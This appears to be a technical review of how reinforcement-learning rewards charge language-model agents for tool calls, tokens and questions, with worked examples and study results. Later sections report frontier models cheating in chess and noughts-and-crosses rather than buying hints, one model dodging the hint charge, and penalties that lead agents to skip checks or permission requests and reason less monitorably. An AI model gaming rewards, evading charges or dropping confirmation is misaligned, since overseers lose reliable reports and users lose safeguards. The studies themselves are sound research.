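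A right answer earns $1 + 0.5\tanh(\gamma(1-u))$, where u is the cost and γ sets how steeply the reward falls as cost rises. With a budget of four calls and γ = 1, finding everything in two calls earns 1.23, in four calls 1, and in eight calls 0.62. A right answer with no calls has found nothing on the checklist, so its cost is 1 and it earns 1, no more than if it had used the whole budget on research. Each training group also includes the stored successful solution, so if every attempt fails without making a call, those attempts all score below the group's average.

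The table gives accuracy and the number of tool calls per task on GAIA. CARE-PO trains one model to respond to a "low" or "high" effort tag in its instructions, and the table shows its results for "low". The 27B result for OTC is from before its collapse.

| | Original model | OTC | CARE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.7 | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.3 | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 |
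| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.3 | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 |

None of the CARE-PO models stopped using tools. On the HotpotQA questions where OTC had sharply reduced accuracy, the 4B model kept its accuracy at 44.8% with 1.25 calls. The 9B model's accuracy on 2Wiki, another test that requires combining facts from several pages, fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with CARE-PO, but only to 70.6% with OTC.

More than half of the reduction in the 9B model's calls on GAIA came from attempts that had previously run to the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had ended in a wrong answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from cutting short attempts that were unlikely to succeed. The judge classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

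### Penalising only the calls a judge rejects

Yang and colleagues used their judge to correct a fault in how a model chose its tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In some runs they added an irrelevant tag, such as "[REFERENCE]", to every factual question. In those runs the model learned to search when it saw the tag, even on a mathematics problem.

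Their remedy subtracts 0.5 for each call that the judge considers unnecessary:

$$r = y - 0.5 \times \text{unnecessary calls}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is not gated. A right answer with two unnecessary calls earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with none.

Necessary calls earn no bonus, because a right answer already rewards any call that helped to produce it. With a bonus, an agent could repeat a needed search and collect the bonus each time, since the judge evaluates each call separately. A bonus can also increase useless calls along with useful ones. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a reward that encouraged an image-reading model to use a zoom tool made it zoom more often both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't.

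The table shows the effect on mathematics problems that carried the tag, from training without the penalty to training with it.

| Tag and test | Search rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label, GSM8K | 40.1% → 0.2% | 83.0% → 92.8% |
| Web index label, DeepMath | 22.6% → 0.0% | 53.4% → 55.2% |
| "[REFERENCE]", GSM8K | 21.3% → 0.1% | 86.4% → 92.0% |
| "[REFERENCE]", DeepMath | 9.5% → 0.2% | 56.4% → 58.6% |

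The penalty removed the pointless searches, and accuracy rose in all four cases. But no search is useful on these problems, so a model that had given up searching would show the same search rates. Yang and colleagues didn't report how the penalty affected factual questions, where searching matters. They also ran each version only once, for 30 training steps.

Whether the agent keeps making useful calls depends on how often the judge wrongly rejects them. If the judge rejects a type of call with probability $q$, the agent should make that call only if Δ is greater than 0.5$q$. For example, a calculator call that raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points is worth making only if the judge rejects such calls less than 40% of the time.

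### Coverage, efficiency and abstention

Some tasks have a known sequence of correct calls, and the reward can then check each step. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models on 20 simulated services, including a bank, an email account and a travel agency. Their reward is

$$R = 0.5V + 0.5C + 0.15E + 0.2N + 0.1A$$

- $V$, validity, measures whether each call names a real tool, supplies the required inputs and runs without an error.
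- $C$, coverage, is the share of the reference steps that the agent completed in a permissible order.
- $E$, efficiency, is the charge for excess calls.
- $N$ is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference solution.
- $A$ is the share of input values that match it.

Coverage favours extra calls, because another attempt may complete a missing step and can't undo a completed one. The efficiency term counters this, but only above a budget $B$:

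$$E = -0.5\,\frac{\max(0,\ \text{calls} - B)}{B}$$

The budget is 1.5 times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up, so a task with four reference calls has a budget of six. If the agent makes nine calls, $E$ is −0.5 × 3/6 = −0.25, which lowers the total reward by 0.0375. The table gives the total reward for several attempts at this task, assuming that every call runs and all matched inputs are correct.

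| Attempt | Steps covered | $E$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct calls | 3 of 4 | 0 | 1.175 |
| 4 correct calls | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.300 |
| 4 correct calls and 2 repeats | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.300 |
| 4 correct calls and 5 repeats | 4 of 4 | −0.25 | 1.263 |
| 4 correct calls and 5 to unrelated tools | 4 of 4 | −0.25 | 1.151 |

Each call above the budget lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing a missing step raises it by 0.125. An agent that lacks one step should therefore keep trying as long as each attempt has more than a 10% chance of success.

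The budget is meant to allow exploration, but the tool-name term partly counteracts this. One call to an unrelated tool, added to four correct ones, lowers $N$ from 1 to 0.8 and the reward by 0.04. This penalty is more than three times the penalty for a call above the budget, and it applies from the first unrelated call.

If no tool can help, the reference solution has no calls and the budget is zero, so the efficiency formula would divide by zero. Abdelaziz and colleagues use a separate rule for these abstention cases, which make up about 8% of the training examples. The agent gets 1 if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise.

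They retrained Qwen3-4B with parts of the reward changed and scored each version on three tests of tool use.

| | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency term | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget equal to the reference count | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On the first two tests, charging for tool calls with no allowance for spare ones did worse than not charging. This is consistent with the worry that strict charges suppress useful calls, but the evidence is weak. Keeping the full reward and changing only the model that wrote the training examples lowered the BFCL score from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as the strict budget did.

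### Instructions and probes

A designer can also try to reduce calls without retraining the model. Sun and colleagues built When2Tool to study this approach. It has 2,700 test tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, and a hard one for a fact about an invented place, which no model could know without the tool. With ordinary instructions, the models called tools far too often. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

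The simplest remedy is to tell the model that tools are expensive and that it should use them sparingly. Sun and colleagues compared such instructions with a probe, a small statistical model that reads the language model's internal state just before the language model starts to write. They trained the probe on 900 tasks with labels from the no-tool test. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the language model. If the probe estimates that no tool is needed, the system starts the language model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the language model continues from there. Otherwise, the system starts the reply with a sentence saying that a tool is needed.

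The table shows averages over six models, relative to ordinary instructions.

| | Calls saved per easy task | Calls saved per hard task | Accuracy lost on easy tasks (points) | Accuracy lost on hard tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| "Do not use any tools" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 18.1 | 41.4 |
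| Probe | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Across all difficulties, the probe cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The instruction to use tools sparingly saved almost as many calls but reduced accuracy by 8.4 points, because it also suppressed calls that the model needed. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool didn't solve this. Llama-3.1-8B often wrote that it would call a tool but didn't call it, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

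When Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a call budget in its prompt on GAIA, it made slightly more calls than without one (8.50 against 8.26), and its accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. CARE-PO training cut the same model's calls by more than half and lowered its accuracy only slightly.

The designer can change the probe's threshold at any time, which is a practical advantage over a charge in training. If a right answer is worth ten times the cost of a call, and the tool always works, the agent should call whenever the probability that it needs the tool is above 0.1. A model trained with a charge would need a new training run to change how readily it calls tools, unless its designers had built in a control like CARE-PO's effort tag.

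When2Tool's invented facts may make the need for a tool unusually easy to detect, but the probe also worked on a more realistic set of search tasks, where it cut calls by up to 56% without reducing accuracy. The probe requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell a model as an online service rarely provide. Its labels apply to whole tasks, so it learns whether an agent needs to search at all, but not whether a fifth search is unnecessary.

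## Setting the price of a resource

The charges for tokens and tool calls depend on a price λ, which a designer can set in two ways. The first is to fix the price and accept whatever use results. For example, if a search costs 1 cent, a right answer is worth 10 cents, and the reward for a right answer is 1, the price of a search should be 0.1. With a fixed price, the agent may search more when tasks get harder, which raises the bill. The second way is to fix a budget, such as an average of four searches per task, and adjust the price until the agent stays within that budget.

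A fixed price is suitable when the designer can buy more of the resource at a known rate, while a budget is suitable when the supply has a real limit, such as the working hours of the depot's only driver, or when the designer doesn't know what λ should be.

### Letting the price adjust

A constrained decision problem asks for the best policy whose average use of a resource stays within a budget:

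$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy π, $J_C(\pi)$ is its average use of the resource and $d$ is the budget. The standard method combines the two parts in one formula, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Since $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, an agent that maximises this formula at a given λ simply faces a charge of λ per unit. The training program measures how much the agent uses at the current price and then sets a new one:

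$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The price rises when use exceeds the budget and falls when use is below it, and $K$ sets the size of the change. The price can't go below zero, because a negative price would be a bonus for using the resource.

Suppose an agent makes ten searches per task when the price is zero, and one fewer for every 0.02 added to the price. The budget is four searches and $K$ is 0.01.

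| Update | Price | Searches per task | Searches over budget | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 7 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 4.75 | 0.75 | 0.1125 |

The overspend halves each time, and the price approaches 0.12. This final price also measures the benefit of a slightly larger budget. The agent stops searching when another search would add less than 0.12 to its chance of a right answer, so the extra budget would raise accuracy at a rate of about 12 percentage points per search. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from a graph of facts, with separate adjustable prices for graph links, steps and tokens, and interprets each price this way.

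### Why the price overshoots

The example assumes that the agent responds to a new price at once, but a learning agent changes gradually. Suppose the agent moves only a quarter of the way towards its best number of searches at the new price after each price update. The table shows the results with the same update rule and with a damped one, which adds 0.02 times the current overspend to the price.

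| After update | Price | Searches | Damped price | Searches with damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 9.3 | 0.18 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 0.16 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 2.6 | 0.13 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 3.8 |

Under the first rule, the price rises as long as use is above the budget of four searches. It peaks just as use falls back to the budget, and the high price then pushes use far below it. Later the price falls too low and use climbs above the budget again. The damped rule starts with a high price, so the agent cuts back sooner, and the extra charge disappears as use approaches the budget.

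Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed this kind of damping in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They trained simulated robots to reach goals while limiting contact with hazards. The ordinary rule led to overshoot or oscillation in most of the tasks, and damping removed most of it. They also used a third term that raises the price when hazard contacts are increasing, so the price could respond before a robot exceeded its limit. Increasing $K$ also reduced the swings in hazard contacts, but the price then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

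### Trade-offs that no price selects

Even a steady price may not produce the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose a research agent has a budget of four searches, as before, and can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Searches | Right answers | Reward at a price of 0.05 | At 0.07 | At 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Search briefly | 4 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
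| Search thoroughly | 10 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Searching briefly is the only policy that makes good use of the budget without exceeding it, but no price per search makes it the best policy. It beats answering from memory only if the price is below 0.0625, and thorough searching only if the price is above 0.075. As the price rises past 0.07, the agent switches from ten searches to none. This can happen whenever the first few units of a resource achieve little by themselves, for instance when a question requires several facts.

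*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the general result that a weighted sum of the objectives can miss some Pareto-optimal policies if the agent's policy must be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If the agent may choose actions at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some set of weights, possibly tied with other policies.

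For example, the agent could search thoroughly on a random 40% of questions and answer the rest from memory. It would still average four searches, and it would get 48% right, 3 points more than by searching briefly. Mixing two policies is enough here, since *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a problem with $K$ objectives needs a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies. But mixing doesn't help if the budget applies to each question, because each thorough search would still use ten searches. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) points out that designers may also want a deterministic policy for safety, accountability or interpretability.

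A fixed price can't select the right mixture either. At exactly 0.07, answering from memory, searching thoroughly and every mixture of the two earn the same reward. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a patrol robot that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at its base. After each step at the base, it has to leave for one of the sites. If time at the base earns more than time at either site, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If one site earns the most, the robot stays there forever. If all three earn the same, every policy earns the same reward, so the robot has no reason to choose the right one.

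They solve this by continuing to update the prices after training, with an agent that has learned to respond to any price. In the search example, thorough searching exceeds the budget by 6 and raises the price by 6$K$ at each update, while answering from memory lowers it by 4$K$. The price stays near 0.07 only if the agent searches thoroughly 40% of the time, which is the right mixture. The oscillation that Stooke and colleagues wanted to remove produces the right average here. If the designer stops the updates, the agent either searches thoroughly on every question or never searches.

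When the budget applies to each question, the agent's input must include how much of it remains, and the reward must penalise exceeding it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) therefore adds the cost so far to the state and penalises every run that exceeds the limit. In the search example, searching briefly becomes the best of the three policies when the penalty for making more than four searches is above 0.45.

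### Language-model agents with a stated budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared ten rewards that depend on a budget in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. The instructions state a budget for the whole task in steps, tool calls or tokens, whereas the token budgets that users can set for reasoning cover a single answer. The program reports what remains after each turn. Stating the budget was not enough by itself, as the 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps before training.

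Two of the rewards use an adjustable price. The simpler one, Rate, charges a price $\Lambda_b$ for exceeding budget $b$ by any amount. The price rises when the share of attempts that overspend, $p_b$, is above a permitted share δ:

$$\Lambda_b \leftarrow \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \Lambda_b + K(p_b - \delta))\big)$$

Each training budget has its own price, so the agent can't exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. Because of the upper limit of 1, solving a task over budget never scores lower than failing it within budget, but overspending can stay above δ.

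If every attempt at a task overspends, Rate's price cancels within the group, like any uniform penalty. The second reward, Dual, therefore adds a penalty that grows with the size of the overspend, up to 0.5 at twice the budget. (Its price is also at most 0.5.)

The table covers five of the ten rewards. For each reward and budget, Lamb and colleagues compared the share of tasks solved within the budget to the share solved under the best reward for that budget.

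| Reward | Treatment of spending | Average gap to the best, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Adjustable price, plus a penalty for the size of the overspend | 2.92 |
| Gate | Solving a task over budget earns nothing | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Fixed charge on all use, with a maximum of 1 | 3.75 |
| Gate-Neg | Any attempt over budget earns −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Adjustable price only | 7.46 |

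The adjustable price performed poorly on its own, and Gate, which has no adjustable price, performed nearly as well as Dual. Most of the comparisons use one training run per reward, so the order of the top three could easily change.

Gate-Neg, which Lamb and colleagues trace to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, generally produced the agents that kept to their budgets most often, but it can make an agent give up too early. Suppose an agent near its limit has probability $q$ of finishing within budget if it continues, and otherwise overspends. Under Gate, continuing has an expected reward of $q$, so the agent should always try. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward is $q - (1-q)$, so the agent should stop unless $q$ is above 0.5.

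### Spending a budget of failures

A budget can also limit failures instead of resources. A cloud service might promise to answer 95% of requests within half a second over a month, which leaves a failure budget of 5%. Operators often keep spare copies of the application running all the time to avoid any failures. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoscaler that runs spare copies only when little of the failure budget is left.

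BACC forecasts the peak demand and corrects the forecast for recent errors. The size of the correction depends on a risk tolerance $a$, the target probability that demand will exceed the corrected forecast. Every five minutes, BACC updates it:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,(v - \varepsilon)$$

Here $v$ is the higher of the recent failure rate and the failure rate since the start of the period, and ε is the permitted rate. The step size η is 1 when failures are above the permitted rate and 0.2 when they are below it, so BACC lowers its risk tolerance five times as fast as it raises it. A second rule lowers the tolerance further when few permitted failures remain. In one test, this rule cut the tolerance from 31.7% to 12.8% when a burst of traffic arrived late in the period. The risk tolerance is roughly one minus the critical ratio, so the cut was like raising the shortage cost from about 2 to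 about 7 times the waste cost.

Liu and colleagues simulated 20 combinations of traffic and service target. A version with a fixed risk tolerance met every target but left 42% to 100% of the permitted failures unused. Adjusting the tolerance to the remaining budget reduced the number of copies by up to 35% while still meeting every target, though the saving varied widely and was zero in one case.

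A test on real servers compared BACC with the autoscaler built into Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications. On steady traffic, BACC used 16.7% fewer copies of the application, but 3.8% of requests failed, compared with 1.9% under the built-in autoscaler. On bursty traffic, BACC used about 50% more copies and kept failures to 4.3%, while the built-in autoscaler's failure rate was 9.7%, above the 5% limit. The saving on steady traffic makes sense only if the operator doesn't mind failures below the limit.

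### One weight for a whole training run

Earlier experiments with penalties for unwanted side effects show that it can be hard to find one good fixed weight. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* tested a range of penalties in SafeLife, a grid game in which agents create or remove patterns of living cells, or walk past them to an exit. The agents receive a penalty, weighted by λ, for disturbing other patterns.

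When the task was to remove patterns, changing the penalty made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, the agents quickly stopped doing the task. Their performance fell before they became any safer, and the damage dropped to near zero only once they had stopped. This resembles the jump from ten searches to none, although poor learning could also cause it. When the task was to create patterns, every trained agent scored below one that did nothing. When the task was to reach an exit, the agents didn't learn at any penalty to avoid fragile patterns and walk through robust ones, and a higher penalty can't help an agent that hasn't learned which actions cause the damage.

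A weight that suits a trained agent can also be too high for a beginner, as the MysteryPath agents showed when they stopped exploring. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, tested a weight that rises with performance. Their agents played 3D games well but kept shaking and spinning in ways that people rarely do. The researchers penalised these movements with the weight

$$\Lambda = \frac{W}{1 + e^{-(V - V_{\text{th}})/h}}$$

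where $V$ is the average score over the last ten episodes, $V_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold, $W$ is the largest weight and $h$ sets how gradually the weight rises. With $W$ = 1, a threshold of 40 and $h$ = 5, the weight is about 0.02 at a score of 20, 0.5 at 40 and 0.88 at 50. The researchers suggest a threshold of 80% of the best score that an agent reaches without the penalty.

In a banana-collecting game, a constant penalty weight of 1 gave the lowest score. It nearly eliminated shaking, but by the end of training the agent spun about as much as one with no penalty. With the adaptive weight, the score stayed close to that of the unpenalised agent, spinning almost disappeared and shaking fell sharply. Ho and colleagues tried only one constant weight in this game, so a smaller one might have worked too.

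The adaptive weight worked less well in a game where the agent had to turn a lot to find a hidden platform. When the agent did well, the weight rose and discouraged turning, so the agent found the platform less often and its score fell. The result was another oscillation, this time because the penalty applied to movements the task needed.

### Reading a price backwards

Any price implies an exchange between the resource and the result, and the designer can check whether that exchange is acceptable. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues (2021) checked published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, seven gave the crash a higher total reward.

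They then calculated how much risk each reward function would accept. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when the probability $p$ of arriving safely satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 if it succeeds and −900 if the car crashes halfway, and staying parked earns 0. The break-even probability of success, $p$, is then 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. Counting the half trip before the crash, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the car averages more than 95 kilometres per crash. Raising that threshold to a million kilometres would require a crash reward of about −10 million.

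None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would approve a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for such a driver. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.)

A realistic crash penalty could stop an inexperienced agent from ever driving, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves. The designer can still judge the trained agent by the true reward.

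The same check works for a price that came from a budget. The budget of four searches gave a price of 0.12, so the agent will make at most about eight extra searches for one more right answer. If a search costs 1 cent, that price implies a right answer is worth about 8 cents. A designer who would pay a dollar for a right answer should set the price at 0.01. In the example, the agent would then make 9.5 searches per task, so the budget of four is far too tight.

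## Costs that push agents towards unpriced actions

A penalty can match the real cost of a resource exactly and still lead to behaviour the designer would reject, because the agent may be able to reach the same goal through actions that carry no penalty. Economists call switching from a more expensive option to a cheaper one substitution.

Let the priced route earn $V_p$ on average before the charge $c$, and let the unpriced route earn $V_u$. The agent takes the unpriced route when

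$$V_u > V_p - c \quad\text{or}\quad c > V_p - V_u$$

Suppose a van delivery is worth 20 to the workshop, and the depot's manager charges the agent 4 per trip, which is what a trip costs. The agent can also call a courier, who is slower, so the delivery is worth only 18. The workshop pays the courier's bill of 12, which is not deducted from the agent's reward. Without the charge for van trips, the agent uses the van. With the charge, the agent's reward is 16 for using the van and 18 for using the courier, so it calls the courier. The value of the delivery after all expenses falls from 16 to 6.

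The courier's bill doesn't appear in the inequality. Whether the agent switches depends on how well the unpriced route scores, not on how much harm it does. (Kimi K2.5's limit on critical steps had a similar gap, since it left redundant sub-agents free.)

### The hint-price experiment

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues tested whether language models turn to cheating as the cost of an honest option rises (*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, 1 January 2026). They studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in two games against a computer: chess and 6-by-6 noughts and crosses, in which four in a row wins.

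In noughts and crosses, a win was worth 10 points and a draw or a loss −1. The model first played a practice game, which it lost because its opponent played perfectly. In the official game it could play unaided, buy a hint that revealed the best next move, or cheat by interfering with the game. The researchers varied the price of a hint and ran each model 20 times at each price. They classified runs by whether the model bought a hint or tried to cheat first, and calculated the share of hint runs among runs of these two kinds.

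For all three models in both games, this share fell roughly linearly as the price rose. GPT-5 was the most likely to buy a hint and Gemini 3 Pro the most likely to cheat. At a price of 11 points, the three models almost never bought a hint, since even a win would leave them with −1, the same as a loss. Three weaker models (o3-mini and the two sizes of gpt-oss) didn't show this pattern and often bought hints even at 11 points.

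Points alone don't explain the gradual decline in hint use. A successful cheat earns 10, while an honest win with one hint earns $10 - c$, so a model that only maximized points would cheat whenever $c$ is above zero. If a model instead acts as if cheating carried a penalty of $m$ points, it prefers the hint as long as $c$ is below $m$. If $m$ also varies from run to run, the share of hint runs falls gradually as $c$ rises. Kroiz and colleagues raise a bias against cheating as one possible explanation, but they don't claim to know what drives the trade-off.

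The researchers call their findings preliminary. The work took two weeks, they don't plan to continue it, and they wondered whether the points system itself made the models behave unusually. The samples are also small, and with 20 runs, a share near one half has a standard error of at least 11 percentage points. The measure leaves out runs with neither a hint nor an attempt to cheat, so part of the decline could come from models that stopped buying hints and lost without cheating. When the researchers removed the hints, models cheated either almost always or almost never.

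An agent can also evade the charge itself. In one run, GPT-5 found a way to get hints without being charged, though it didn't do so again when the researchers repeated that step 20 times.

There is still little evidence on price, because the closest later work varied other things. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) made puzzles harder, which lowers the chance that honest play succeeds and so lowers $V_p$. It tested five models on three puzzles at five difficulty levels, with ten runs of each combination. For most models and puzzles, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. In a separate test with several games in a row, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Setting a price too high, even briefly, could therefore have a lasting effect on an agent with a long memory.

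### Why a check looks like waste

Substitution doesn't have to involve cheating. An agent that pays for tokens or actions can also save by leaving out a check. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability $e$, a check corrects a share $f$ of the errors, and the check uses $k$ tokens at a price of λ each. If a right answer earns 1, the check is worth making only if

$$e f > \lambda k$$

If an agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and has a 10% chance of error, a check that corrects 30% of errors is worth 0.03. If the check uses 1,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.05 per thousand, the agent should skip it. That is the right decision if the lost reward reflects all the harm of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the check is worth 0.3, but the agent will still skip it because its reward doesn't include the extra harm.

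Penalties can discourage asking permission and explaining one's reasoning even more strongly. If the program that scores the task checks only whether the agent deleted the files, asking whether the user wanted them deleted incurs a penalty and earns no reward. A clear explanation helps the person who reads it, but it doesn't change the final answer, so it earns no reward either. Any penalty, however small, is then enough to make the agent drop both.

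The evidence on verification is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) trained models with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model used 37% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post by Luc Feron and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, cites a result from the same work in which backtracks per answer fell from 19.14 to 6.39. Shorter answers contain fewer backtracks, but in the post's own training runs on mathematics, backtracks per token also fell.

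The post also reports a test of Qwen3-4B on a task that required thorough checking. The model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one. Before training, it usually went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps of training with a length penalty, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong answers, it had judged whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain. Telling the model to work step by step restored the word-by-word method, which suggests that training had changed its habits rather than its ability. Accuracy on a mathematics competition held up throughout, so a designer who tracked only that score would have missed the change.

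Other results support cutting checks. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suppressed the words that tend to open passages in which a model confirms what it has already established. This shortened the output while keeping accuracy the same or improving it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) interrupted unneeded checks with a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. A firmly worded sentence ended the check, but a weakly worded one could set off repeated checks, which wasted more tokens.

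Ideally, a penalty would remove the empty checks and leave the useful ones. A model's confidence might help distinguish them. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), models trained on confidence estimates checked their work more when their confidence was low. At the lowest confidence, their answers were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's, and nearly all the answers they corrected involved an explicit check. A uniform penalty per token would penalise these answers the most.

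But when Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped models partway through their reasoning in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, they found that wrong early answers often came with high confidence. They also found that mild pressure in a prompt did little harm. Announcing a token limit and asking Qwen3-14B to be concise shortened its reasoning by 12% to 17%, with small and mixed changes in accuracy at a given length. Asking it to give a usable answer early raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5% when they cut it off at 512 tokens. Instructions like these, given to a trained model, may have weaker effects than a penalty during training.

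### Fewer questions to users

The effect of charging agents for questions is clearer in theory than in the evidence. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches an agent should accept before it asks a person. In its worked example, the agent asks at once if submitting a question costs up to 1.5, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. If the fee is very high, the agent keeps searching past the point where an agent that had already asked would stop, because a successful search would still save the fee. Charging for questions therefore makes agents search more, which is worthwhile only if the searches are low-cost and harmless.

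Scores for interactive agents can build in the same pressure. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) scores robots that look for a particular object. A successful search earns

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_t w_t n_t\Big)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of questions of type $t$ and $w_t$ is their weight. A failed search earns zero. With a weight of 0.1, a robot that would succeed 80% of the time should ask a question only if the answer raises its chance above about 88%. Since all failures score zero, the robot gets no extra credit for a question that prevents an especially costly one.

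The definition of an unnecessary question also matters. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, labels a question unnecessary if it concerns information already in the task. By that standard, asking someone to confirm an instruction before an irreversible step would be unnecessary.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, shows how much this could matter. Of 609 questions the agents asked, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, 24% concerned one the user had left out, and 23% concerned neither. Users may have wanted some of the questions about requirements they had stated. When users asked to review an action before it was taken, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm.

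Users left out the most on tasks that involved finding information. Even on these tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily help. Attempts that included a question scored better than other attempts at the same task for four models and worse for five. These results don't measure efficiency pressure directly. Measuring it would require training the same agent with and without a penalty for questions, so the effect of such a penalty on real agents is still largely unknown.

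### Reasoning that people can follow

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a monitor could predict misbehaviour and other properties from this reasoning in 24 environments. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax. A penalty on each token rewards the model for reasoning less, which tends to make it harder to monitor.

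These tests compared models at different effort settings, not models trained with and without a length penalty. The two available results on length penalties appear to conflict. Both come from a multiple-choice test that includes a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. When a model switches to the suggested answer, its reasoning counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint's influence. According to the LessWrong post, Arora and Zanette concluded that length penalties make reasoning less faithful, but the post's own results showed more faithful reasoning.

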